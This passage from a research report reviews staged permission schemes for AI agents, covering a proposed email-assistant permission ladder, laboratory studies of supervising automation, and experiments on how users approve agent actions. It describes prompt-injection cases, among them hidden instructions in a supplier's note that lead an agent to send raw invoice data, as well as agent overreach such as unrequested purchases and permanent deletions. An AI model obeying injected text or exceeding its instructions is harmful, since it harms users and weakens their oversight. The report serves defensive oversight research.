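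The section cites no evidence that this works, such as a trial, an incident count or a comparison with immediate access. It also doesn't say how long a phase should last or what result would justify the next one. Limiting access hardly needs a trial, but one is needed to test the assumption that people learn the agent's limits in the early phases.

The agencies seem to envisage only a few stages of agent power for now. In the introduction to the guidance, they say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never grant them broad or unrestricted access. Developers should also make sure that an agent approved for such tasks cannot move into riskier ones by itself. An organisation that followed this guidance could give an agent more freedom within low-risk work, but would have little room to assign it riskier work until security practices and standards mature.

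The agencies also recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly and setting expiry dates for authority that one agent delegates to another. A hypothetical case shows why permissions need regular review. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's access, and can change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert.

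The advice applies to an organisation's whole deployment, not to each user. If a company completes its phases in June, an employee who joins in July will start with the agent at full power, without the practice that earlier users had. To protect newcomers, the company would need a second rule for when each individual gets more access.

### One ladder or several

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. As users move from operator towards observer, they lose some of the ways of correcting the agent that they have practised, so the roles are not a course that takes people from beginner to expert.

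In Feng and colleagues' example, an agent helps to prepare a research report. A user acting as a collaborator can edit the agent's plan and take over if the agent gets stuck in an endless search. A user acting as a consultant may be unable to take over and cannot freely edit the agent's output, so they must ask for changes and wait for a revision.

The lowest level, the operator role, isn't necessarily for beginners either. Feng and colleagues consider it well suited to high-stakes work that demands expertise, and they note that a fairly weak agent can run autonomously on a simple, well-defined task. The steepest learning may also come in the early roles, because collaborators must work out what to delegate. By these definitions, a new Claude Code user in auto mode starts roughly as an approver, the fourth of the five roles.

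A single global setting gives the user one role for every kind of action. In Codex, for example, Michael and Roesner found that automatic review applied to all the tools in a session, so users could not turn it on for only some of them. The developers of PegasusAI Studio intend a separate promotion for each kind of action, which a global setting rules out.

Separate ladders also make sense because actions differ in how much harm they can do and how easily they can be reversed. The six agencies recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and matching safeguards to each class. Similarly, a user who lifts a block in Claude Code must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the particular branch of code to overwrite. The approval covers only that one action unless the user makes it permanent.

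Separate ladders mean more settings and probably more prompts, and Michael and Roesner point to research in which people overwhelmed by permission requests granted too much. A product could limit the number of settings and prompts by using one ladder for each of a few broad kinds of action, such as reading, drafting, sending and deleting.

Permission for a broad kind of action can include dangerous ones. "Accept edits" in Claude Code, for example, also lets the agent delete files inside the working folder without asking. A rule that lets the agent run any Python program lets it do almost anything on the computer, so auto mode suspends such rules.

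Two permissions can also be much riskier together than apart. In OWASP's example of a hijacked email assistant, the attacker could steal information only because the assistant could both read a stranger's message and send mail. The rules for sending therefore have to account for what the agent has read.

### A worked ladder for the email assistant

The following scheme applies these ideas to the email assistant. Its thresholds are invented, and nobody has tested it. The assistant can read the whole mailbox from the start, except for folders the user excludes. Sending and deleting each have their own series of permission levels.

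| Stage | Sending | Deleting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes drafts only | Lists the messages it would delete |
| 2 | Sends each message after approval | Moves approved batches to a recoverable bin |
| 3 | Sends to colleagues without asking, and asks about everyone else | Bins up to 50 newsletters a day without asking, and asks about the rest |

At stage 1, the mail server blocks the assistant's account from sending or deleting messages. The deletion list covers the full mailbox rather than a test inbox like the one in Yue's case. At stage 3, the assistant can send only to colleagues, a limit that works like the address restriction in OpenAI's workspace agents. No stage allows permanent deletion.

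*Promotion to stage 2* depends mainly on the user, who will check each action. For sending, the user first works through 50 real drafts, then takes a test with 40 more, ten of which contain planted errors such as a wrong recipient or a promise the user never made. To pass, the user must catch at least eight of the errors and accept at least 24 of the 30 sound drafts, so a user who rejects everything fails. The product never sends a planted draft, even if the user approves it.

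Planting more errors makes the test better at screening out careless users. With ten errors and a pass mark of eight, a user who catches 90% of errors has a 93% chance of meeting the first condition, and a user who catches half has a 5% chance. With five errors and a pass mark of four, the second user's chance rises to 19%. Unlimited retakes would also weaken the test. After five attempts with ten errors each, about a quarter of users who catch half the errors would have met the condition at least once. Anyone who fails therefore does another 50 drafts before trying again with new errors.

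People are more alert during a test than in everyday use, so at stage 2 the product continues to plant an occasional error among the real requests and immediately tells the user whether they caught it. Deletion has a separate test, in which the planted errors are requests to delete messages worth keeping.

*Promotion to stage 3* depends mainly on the agent's reliability, because nobody will check these actions beforehand. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 messages go wrong, the maker would need about 3,000 messages in a row without a failure. A user who sends 20 a day would take 150 days to produce that record. The maker should instead pool records of the same kind of message from many users of the same version. Each user should still have to choose the wider setting.

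*Demotion* can happen in several ways:

- The user can return to any earlier stage at once.
- A serious incident, such as a message to the wrong person, moves that kind of action back one stage. If the software was at fault, the maker moves every affected user back.
- A user who misses two planted errors in a row returns to stage 1 for that kind of action and retakes the test.
- A new model or a major change to the tools ends stage 3 until the new version has its own record.
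- Signs of hidden instructions move both sending and deleting back to stage 1, because an attacker could use either.

After a serious incident, the user needs 50 more actions without a failure before moving up again. In Claude Code, by contrast, a single approval can end the demotion.

If users lose a convenience by reporting an incident, some won't report it. The product should therefore also track signs that don't depend on reports, such as a user restoring a message from the bin or sending a correction minutes after the agent's email. A restored message doesn't always mean that the agent made a mistake, so the product should check with the user before counting it towards demotion.

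## Laboratory experiments on restricted interfaces and supervised automation

In the email ladder above, errors are planted among a user's drafts on the assumption that people learn to catch an agent's mistakes by encountering some. Psychologists have tested that assumption, and also whether a restricted start teaches beginners anything they can use later. In some experiments, beginners used a word processor or a phone with some functions switched off. In others, people supervised automation that almost always worked until the researchers made it fail. These experiments long predate AI agents, but the researchers assigned people to different kinds of start and measured how they performed afterwards.

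### Beginners with fewer functions

In *Training wheels in a user interface* (1984), Carroll and Carrithers modified a commercial word processor so that beginners could not reach the error states that typically trapped them. The blocked functions stayed on the screen but did not work. Twelve novices used this version to learn simple tasks, such as creating and printing a letter, and twelve others used the complete version.

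The novices with the training version learned substantially faster and did better on a comprehension test afterwards. Those with the complete version spent almost a quarter of their time recovering from errors that the training version prevented.

That lost time may explain much of the difference in speed. If a beginner spends 15 minutes of every hour getting out of the wrong menu, blocking the menu saves those minutes even if the beginner understands the program no better. The comprehension test is better evidence of learning because people took it after the training. They had presumably used the extra time to practise what they came to learn.

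*Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System* (1984) describes two experiments by the same researchers, one in which people learned by doing and one in which they learned from a book. The training version made learning more efficient in both. In *Prompting, feedback and error correction in the design of a scenario machine*, Carroll and Kay restricted learners further, to a single path through each procedure. Their learners also got started more easily than people trained on the commercial system, and a version that gave prompts and corrected errors automatically was especially efficient. But a program that allows only one path and corrects every error ought to make the first hour easy even for someone who could not manage without it.

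The case for staged access depends on how users perform once the restrictions end. Catrambone and Carroll (1987), in *Learning a word processing system with training wheels and guided exploration*, tested this by moving learners from a restricted "training wheels" version of a word processor to the full one. These learners performed its advanced editing functions better than people who had trained on the full system from the start. By analogy with the worked example above, this result would put t above 1.

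Leung, Findlater and colleagues, in *Multi-Layered Interfaces to Improve Older Adults’ Initial Learnability of Mobile Applications* (2010), describe the same experiment and link the advantage to the training-wheels learners spending less time making mistakes. This is the best result for staging in the early research, but it concerns skill at editing, and a beginner who struggles with an editing function mostly loses time.

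### When the difficulty came later

Leung and colleagues got a different result in an experiment with an address book on a mobile phone. They recruited 16 people aged 65 to 81 and 16 aged 21 to 36, none of whom had used a smartphone for more than calls. Half of each age group began with a reduced version that had five menu functions, and the other half had all 24 from the start. Everyone first learned to add, edit and delete a contact. They then all had to use the full version to set up voice dialling, send a text message and add a custom ringtone.

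Participants moved on only after completing the basic tasks twice in a row with few unnecessary button presses. None of the commercial agents described above bases promotion on demonstrated skill in this way.

The reduced version helped while people were using it. On their first attempt at the basic tasks, older participants took 338 seconds on average with five functions and 641 seconds with 24. After a 30-minute break, participants in both age groups who had learned on the reduced version still made fewer unnecessary button presses.

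The advantage ended when participants moved to the full version. Those who had started with five functions took longer on the basic tasks, which they had already mastered, than those who had used the full version throughout. On the new tasks, Leung and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in time or unnecessary steps.

The experimenters also helped anyone who was stuck for more than two minutes. Ten older participants needed this, five from each group.

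| Version at the start | Times helped with basic tasks | Times helped with advanced tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five functions | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| All 24 functions | 7 | 9 | 16 |

These figures strongly suggest that the reduced version delayed the need for help without lowering it much overall. In the basic tasks alone, it appeared to cut that need by about 70%, but users needed almost all of the avoided help later. With only ten people in the sample, the near-equal totals could be a coincidence.

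One likely reason for the poor transfer is that the full version looked different. Its menus ran to a second page, and functions that people had learned were in new places. Participants rated how easy it was to remember where functions were on a six-point scale, and the average fell from 4.6 to 3.6 among those who switched versions but barely changed in the other group. One older participant objected that anyone who learned both versions would have "two things to worry about".

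The training-wheels word processor avoided this problem by displaying the functions it blocked. Leung and colleagues suggest that this may be why its learners transferred their skills and the learners in their own phone study did not, although the tasks also differed. The word-processing tasks were long and done once, whereas the phone tasks were short and repeated.

An agent product could follow the word processor's example and show "send" and "delete" as locked controls from the first day. This would solve only part of the problem, because people direct an agent mostly in words and have few menus to relearn. Moving to the next stage of access changes their routine more than it changes the interface. Someone who has spent two months correcting drafts before pressing send may find that the agent now sends messages without showing them a draft first.

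Later research doesn't settle which result is more typical. *A Review on Error-Inclusive Approaches to Software Documentation and Training* (van der Meij and Flacke, 2020) found only a limited set of studies on training wheels. The technique generally helped people complete more tasks in less time during training, but researchers seldom measured the effects afterward, and when they did the results were mixed. Leung and colleagues also describe a layered web portal with which 11 older adults made fewer errors over two visits, the second including advanced tasks. But they compared it with a commercial portal that differed in other ways, so the layers may not have been the cause.

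Too much restriction can also leave people worse prepared. In a 1988 text-editing experiment, researchers compared three degrees of constraint on learners. For complex procedures, people did worse on the final test after training that either constrained them completely or left them entirely to themselves. They did best after free practice with feedback on whether they were following the procedure and the ability to reset the system whenever they liked.

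The learners who had freedom without feedback did badly, so freedom was not what made the difference. Wiedenbeck, Zila and McConnell (1995), in *End-user training*, also found that structure helped. They trained fairly experienced computer users on a software package, and those who worked through set exercises, with or without guided exploration, were faster and made fewer errors than those who only explored.

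The 1988 result supports the earlier suggestion that an agent's first stage should limit consequences more than actions. The assistant might even delete messages from the start, as long as the user sees each deletion and can undo it. This would not work for sending, because the user can't take back an email that a customer has read.

### Supervising automation that rarely fails

A word processor does nothing until someone presses a key, so the learners in those experiments made all the mistakes themselves. Someone using an agent also has to catch the agent's mistakes. Research on pilots, plant operators and others who supervise automation is closer to that task.

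*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments to see how people's performance changes with the degree of automation. The degree rises as a machine does more of the work at each stage of a task, and as it moves beyond gathering information to choosing and carrying out actions. According to Johnson's (2025) summary of the results, more automation can improve routine performance and reduce workload, but people become less aware of the situation and recover less well when the automation fails.

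If the same holds for agents, each increase in an agent's access makes the user's routine work easier but makes failures harder to handle. A user who moves from approving emails to checking them after they are sent needs to be a better supervisor, despite getting less practice.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, cite an experiment in which pilots had to deal with ice forming on an aircraft. One aid showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and another also recommended a response. Both aids improved the pilots' decisions when the aids were correct, but when the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially if the aid had recommended a response.

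Manzey and colleagues tested three automated aids in a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, the operator had to identify the fault, order the correct repair and keep the oxygen and pressure steady in the meantime. The first aid offered a diagnosis, the second added a list of steps to take, and the third carried out those steps itself once the operator confirmed the diagnosis. The third works much like an AI agent with an approval prompt.

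The 56 engineering students in this experiment did better with an aid than without one, and best with the aid that did everything. But the first time an aid gave a wrong diagnosis, up to half of the students using an aid accepted it. This happened about as often with the simplest aid as with the most automated. Users may therefore accept mistakes as readily from a product that only makes suggestions, like an email assistant at the drafting stage, as from one that acts, although with a suggestion they still have a chance to stop the mistake later.

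Eighteen students accepted the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong. They spent no longer than usual on each reading, whereas students who caught the error slowed down as soon as the readings didn't fit. Manzey and colleagues call checking the readings without noticing the error "looking but not seeing". It is a problem for any rule that uses activity logs to decide who gets wider access. If a product treated opening every draft as proof of careful review, it would give wider access to users who checked their drafts the way these 11 students checked the readings.

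Afterwards the students ran the system by hand again. Those who had used the two simpler aids were better at keeping it stable than in their first manual session. Those whose aid had done everything showed no comparable improvement, although they had become better at diagnosing faults. The students improved at the parts of the job they were still doing. Someone who stops editing an assistant's drafts might likewise stop getting better at editing, which matters if they have to return to the drafting stage after an incident.

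Researchers disagree about how far such findings extend beyond the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data like these can predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because they regard such systems as essentially unpredictable. An agent with access to email, files and payments is probably such a system. On that view, the experiments can suggest which problems to look for in an agent's users but not how common those problems will be.

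### Training with deliberate failures

Bahner and colleagues used an earlier version of the same simulation to test whether people become more watchful after experiencing automation failures. Participants who had experienced missed alarms became more watchful for them, but not for wrong diagnoses.

The researchers told all 24 students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid missed two of the ten faults during training. These students recorded each fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly during training. All the students then ran the system for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred and the aid failed to report the tenth and the thirteenth.

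| Training | Overlooked the first unreported fault | Overlooked the second unreported fault |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 80% | 22% |
| Warning and two real failures | 18% | 18% |

The warning alone did little. After the aid had handled nine faults in a row correctly, four out of five students who had received only the warning missed the first unreported fault. They did almost as well as the other group on the second one. They seem to have learned about as much from one real failure as the other group had learned from the training.

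Staging may move incidents into the training period without reducing their total. The warned students overlooked about 1.0 of the two unreported faults on average, and the students who had seen failures overlooked about 0.4. But the second group had already faced two other unreported faults during training. If they overlooked those at the same rate as the warned students did later, their total would be about 1.4, and the training would have prevented no oversights overall. It would still have been worthwhile, because overlooking a fault during training harms nobody.

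A low-risk first stage could help in the same way. Users might overlook just as many of the agent's failures overall, but the first one, which could otherwise be serious, would happen when the worst outcome was a bad summary. This would reduce the severity of incidents but not their number, and only if users found out about the early failures, as the experimenter's feedback ensured they did in the laboratory.

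The two groups did equally badly on the last fault, which the aid misdiagnosed. About three quarters of all the students accepted the wrong diagnosis. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, which Bahner and colleagues describe, the aid instead gave wrong diagnoses during training. Students then checked its diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful for faults when it reported none.

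Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function. For an email assistant, this would mean separate practice with failures such as wrong recipients, invented promises and messages missing from a summary. Mittal and colleagues asked agent users about 23 kinds of failure, so a complete course might be long. A developer would probably have to choose the few kinds that do the most damage at the next stage.

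Even then, some people would still make the errors they had practised catching. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes from earlier research that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong, and that experts show it as well as beginners. This is compatible with Bahner and colleagues' results, in which training with failures greatly reduced oversights but 18% of students still made them. A product that relies on user training should therefore keep another safeguard for its most harmful actions.

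The same review finds that people become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. The students in the simulation had to record a reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared. People who use agents have a similar problem, because they usually hand work to an agent so they can do something else in the meantime.

### Early success and early failure

A low-risk stage gives users their first impression of an agent, usually a good one. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested how much first impressions matter. They gave 88 engineering students the aid that did everything once the user confirmed. For half of them, its first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then worked correctly for 5 or 20 faults before giving a final, wrong diagnosis. The table shows how many students accepted that final diagnosis.

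| First impression | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| The aid worked | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| The aid failed | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Altogether, 9 of the 44 students with no experience of failure followed the wrong advice, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen the aid fail. Only 11 people made the error, so the evidence isn't strong. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 5% of the time, by an exact test.

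The early failure also lowered the students' own ratings of their trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But they did not check less as their trust recovered. They still looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% among students who had not seen a failure.

This difference is encouraging for staged access, because users need some trust in an agent to get any use from it, but they also need to keep checking its work after a promotion. In this experiment, one failure was enough to establish the habit of checking, and participants kept it through a run of successes. The run lasted only two hours, and it is unknown whether the habit would survive two months of faultless summaries.

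The experiment also partly tested whether easy successes make people worse supervisors. Trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks among students whose aid kept working. But students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses accepted the wrong one less often than those who had seen 5, though the difference was not significant. Whether students had ever seen the aid fail seems to have mattered more than how long it had worked.

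This suggests that after a trouble-free first stage, people are about as likely to miss an agent's failures as they were at the start. In the terms of the worked example, t for this skill would be close to zero and not clearly negative. With 22 people in each cell, Manzey and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. But the result fits the heavy early reliance on AI advisers that Jones and colleagues found.

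### Removing errors and showing them

Blocking errors helps beginners learn an interface, whereas supervisors of automation benefit from seeing errors in training. Both results can be true because the errors are of different kinds. A beginner lost in the wrong menu learns little and wants to get back to the letter they were writing, so the training version blocks that mistake. Supervisors have to recognise the machine's mistakes, which they can practise only if the machine sometimes makes them.

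Users of agents need both skills. A restricted first stage may well make it easier to learn to operate the product, for example to word a request clearly and find the activity log. But these experiments provide no evidence that a first stage in which nothing goes wrong would teach users to notice when the agent has misread a request or deleted the wrong thing.

Removing errors may not be the best way to teach people to operate software either. Van der Meij and Flacke describe *error management training*, in which learners get difficult tasks and little guidance, so they are almost certain to make mistakes. The trainer tells them that mistakes are a good way to learn and lets them try to recover before stepping in. In 2008 Keith and Frese combined 24 studies of this method, most of which involved software. Its learners performed no better during training than people steered away from errors,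 but they did better on tests afterwards, especially on tasks they had not practised.

Training wheels show roughly the opposite pattern, with reliable benefits during training and uncertain ones afterwards. Performance after training matters more for staging, because that is when users have an agent that can do serious damage. Error management training helped most with new tasks, which is relevant to staging because a promotion gives users something new to supervise. But learners in those studies dealt with their own errors, so the benefit might not extend to catching an agent's errors.

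Van der Meij and Flacke think the two methods would work well together. A training version could block the errors that are too hard for a beginner to undo and leave the manageable ones for practice. For the email assistant, the first stage would block permanent deletion and messages to outsiders but would not hide the assistant's mistakes. It could also include planted errors, like those in the ladder above.

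People may be surprisingly willing to do such exercises. In research that van der Meij and Flacke review, manuals explained common errors at the point where readers were likely to make them. After completing a step correctly, readers went back 14% of the time and made the mistake on purpose to see how to fix it.

Planted errors have drawbacks, though. The students in the supervision experiments were there for a paid session and had little reason to stop using an aid after it failed. An ordinary user whose new assistant gets a date wrong on the first morning may uninstall it unless the product quickly explains that the error was an exercise. Choosing how often to plant errors is also hard. Bahner and colleagues' aid missed a fifth of the faults in training, which is probably far more than a good agent would get wrong in routine work. Manzey and colleagues got a lasting change in checking from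 one failure, so a few well-chosen exercises might be enough.

These results also strengthen the objection to promoting people for a clean record. Many of those promoted would be in the same position as the warned students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment just before the first unreported fault.

### How far the results apply to agents

None of these experiments counted incidents. Carroll and his colleagues measured learning, Leung and colleagues measured time and button presses, and the Berlin researchers measured whether people noticed faults in their life-support experiments. Noticing a fault prevents an incident only if there is still time to act. For example, a user can correct a wrong recipient if they notice it before the message is sent.

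The simulation made diagnoses easy to check. Each fault had its own symptoms, and an operator could usually confirm a diagnosis by looking at two to four readings. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, the readings unmistakably contradicted the wrong diagnosis. An agent's mistakes are often less clear-cut. A user may have to remember a meeting from last month to see that a polite, fluent email makes a promise the company can't keep.

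The participants were also engineering students who had spent hours learning the system and knew they were supposed to check it. Many people who install an assistant have had no training and no instruction to check its work. For both reasons, ordinary users may overlook more failures than the students did. But people have more at stake in their own inbox than in a simulated space capsule, which may make them more careful.

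The experiment's short duration is a more serious limitation. Manzey and colleagues note that people usually develop habits of relying on automation over months or years, while their experiment had only a few hours. They could not tell how this affected the size of the effects. A first stage for an agent might last weeks, with long gaps between sessions, and the product may change during that time. The aid in the simulation stayed the same, so the students never had to check whether what they had learned about it was still true.

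Research with language models has begun to repeat parts of this work, but with models that give advice rather than take actions. The experiment by Jones and colleagues, described above, supports the view that people learn much from failures only when they find out about them. It does not show whether someone who has learned to doubt an adviser's answers would also stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder.

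## Experiments on how people approve or stop agent actions

In many staged schemes, users must at first approve each action, so the protection at that stage depends on how many bad requests they refuse. Recent experiments gave language-model agents to people less prepared than the engineering students in the life-support simulation. Participants approved between a quarter and two thirds of the requests that went beyond or against their instructions, depending on how the software presented the requests.

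### Approval, automated review and rules set in advance

The most direct test is an online experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants were 113 people in the US who did not work in software, and they supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day. The assistant took 18 actions while sorting the inbox, getting the user to the airport and finishing the travel plans. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass that nobody had requested.

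Each participant used one of three designs. People in the *approval group* allowed or denied every action. In the *review group*, an AI model first assessed the actions, and participants decided only on the ten it had not cleared. People in the *rules group* first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The software then applied their rules and automatically ran five harmless actions outside these categories.

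| Group | People | Overreach blocked | Average prompts | Average time on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

After adjustment for differences between actions, the rules group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the approval group (95% confidence interval 8 to 32) and 14.5 points less than the review group. Only the difference from the approval group remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

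Members of the approval group allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the overreach, so they were not approving requests blindly. The assistant completed an average of 2.8 overreach actions with the prompts and would have completed all seven without them.

The review group's result is more surprising because the model had flagged all seven overreach actions, along with three necessary ones. Participants knew that the assistant asked when it was unsure, yet they approved 46% of the overreach, so every failure here came from the person making the final decision. Blocking all ten flagged actions would have prevented the overreach, but the user would have missed the ride to the airport. Seven scripted actions are too few to show how well such a model works in general.

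Having fewer prompts didn't make people more selective either, although the research on overwhelmed users that Michael and Roesner cite suggests it should. The review group had ten prompts, compared with 18 for the approval group, but blocked slightly less.

### Which actions people let through

In the approval group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Four other actions were approved by 12 people each: adding $12 travel insurance, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading recent bank transactions and reading private messages. Eleven people let it buy a $25 lounge pass, and seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

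In the review group, 84% approved the airport call, half approved the insurance and 30% approved the public post. Between 36% and 43% approved each of the other four actions. People in the rules group saw a prompt only for actions they had set to "ask", and those who saw one had the highest approval rate for all seven actions. All 31 who were asked about the airport call approved it. About three quarters let the assistant read private messages, around six in ten approved each of the bank transactions, insurance, lounge pass and deletion, and just under half approved the public post.

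Many users would be glad of a call to the airport, so some of this overreach would not count as an incident. Leaving out the call lowers the approval group's rate from 40% to 32% and the rules group's from 67% to 61%, so most of the problem remains. Permanent deletion is more worrying, because a user can't recover the file but can usually cancel an unwanted insurance policy. The approval group allowed the deletion and the insurance equally often.

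### Why "ask" gave little protection

The rules group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules produced 199 prompts about overreach, and participants approved 133 of them. Another 15 overreach actions ran automatically under "allow" rules, while "never" rules blocked 31. Participants had explicitly approved about nine in ten of the overreach actions that went ahead.

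Yan explains this as a gap between having a preference and committing to a rule. Choosing "ask" postpones the decision until the assistant is waiting for an answer, even though it looks like a cautious compromise. For private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". A "never" rule would not have blocked any necessary actions there, but people could not have known that when they wrote the rule. The "never" rules blocked the 31 overreach actions, but they also blocked 11 necessary actions that did not involve private information.

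This explains how the decisions came back to users, but not why those users then approved more than the approval group did. Part of the difference is selection, since people who had chosen "never" saw no prompt to refuse. But even if every action blocked by a "never" rule counts as a refusal, the rules group personally approved 133 of its 245 overreach actions, or 54%, compared with 40% in the approval group. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that the important limits were already in place, but the experiment did not test this.

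Participants also approved some actions that conflicted with answers they had given about similar actions before the scripted day. In 56 cases, a participant in the rules group who had answered "never" later received a prompt about a matching overreach action, and in 24 of those cases the participant approved it. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a user's own sense of control is a poor basis for deciding when to allow wider automation.

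The study has several weaknesses. Participants spent about 11 minutes on it, and the assistant had no access to their real money or messages, so they may have been more careless than they would be at home. Yan assigned participants to groups at random at first, but later put a batch of new participants only in the rules group to even up the numbers. Among the 94 people from the randomised phase, the gap between the rules and approval groups was slightly larger, at 25 points, although only 16 of them had written rules. Yan worked independently without access to an ethics board, so the study had no formal ethics review, though participants gave informed consent.

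The results suggest that a stage in which users approve the agent's actions limits harm only partly. A "never" rule stopped every action it covered, which supports withholding functions that beginners don't yet need rather than asking them to approve each use.

The experiment cannot show whether people get better at approving agent actions with practice. It lasted one session, and nobody told participants which actions had gone beyond the request, so they had little to learn from.

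### What the prompt shows

People may approve bad requests because the approval prompt leaves out what they need to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the raw rows.

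They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 people for each kind. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
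| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the consequence prompt showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. The user had to judge whether that was allowed.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether organising that information around the consequence helped further. The adjusted difference was 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The consequence prompt did not help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the two fullest prompts.

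Two products could therefore both have an "approval stage", yet users of one could miss twice as much as users of the other. However, the better prompt takes twice as long to answer, which gives people a reason to leave the stage early.

Unsafe requests are also much rarer in practice than in this experiment. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe, and users of the consequence prompt refuse requests at the same rates as these volunteers did. They would stop about 8 unsafe requests and wrongly refuse about 140 legitimate ones. Real users would probably start approving more requests of both kinds.

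Better displays don't always lead to better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. In the first, participants could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser and approve irreversible actions. They still got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes.

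The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Users could learn the same habit from an approval stage that shows them many sensible-looking steps but seldom shows whether the result was correct.

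### Approving every step, or stopping the agent

Approval might also help by keeping people involved enough to understand the agent's work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, including paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some approved or corrected each step, some did both, and the rest only watched.

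User involvement made little difference overall. The agent reached the correct result 54% of the time with no involvement, 53% when people approved each step, 47% when they only edited the plan, and 56% when they did both. Approving each step clearly helped with one task, a trip to Japan, in which the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. The success rate on that task rose from 6% to 23% among people who could not edit the plan. But on a simple alarm-setting task, where the original plan was correct, editing the plan lowered the success rate from 95% to 75%.

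Participants also said whether they trusted the final result. Their answers matched the actual outcome about 65% of the time, whether or not they had approved each step. Three of the six plans were faulty, and 79% to 97% of the people who could not edit them trusted each one. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so these error rates are out of date. Approving each step did not improve people's judgement, and this matters more here because an approval stage is supposed to teach users when to trust the agent.

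People who reported more experience with automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the result was correct (a correlation of −0.20). This may reflect the kind of people who use assistants a lot, but it does not support a rule that gives users wider access based on time spent using agents.

Agents that ask for confirmation less often may work better than agents that ask at every step. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared an agent that asked at selected points with one that asked only at the end. Of 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, and tasks with these checks took 13.5% less time on average because people caught errors before the agent built on them. The study measured how efficiently people repaired mistakes and did not test whether the checks prevented harm.

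Other products let the agent proceed and rely on the user to stop it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined people supervising agents that operate websites on screen. The websites contained dark patterns, designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make. Supervision made people less likely to fall for the dark patterns in 14 of 16 tasks, partly because participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected.

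This safety came with unfinished work. Eight participants also described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. A stop button is therefore a weak safeguard for anything fast and irreversible, such as sending an email. Yan suggests a short countdown before reversible actions, which would at least give the user time to press the button.

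### Whether people get better at it

The closest evidence on learning comes from 36 programmers who worked with a coding agent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave them two rounds of three short tasks. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one that visibly failed an automatic check, and one that passed the check but had a hidden defect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions. Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had actually performed.

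Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. The improvement remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. In the second round, participants' checks were better targeted, and they more often understood the results. They did not check more often, as more than nine in ten had already done some extra checking in the first round.

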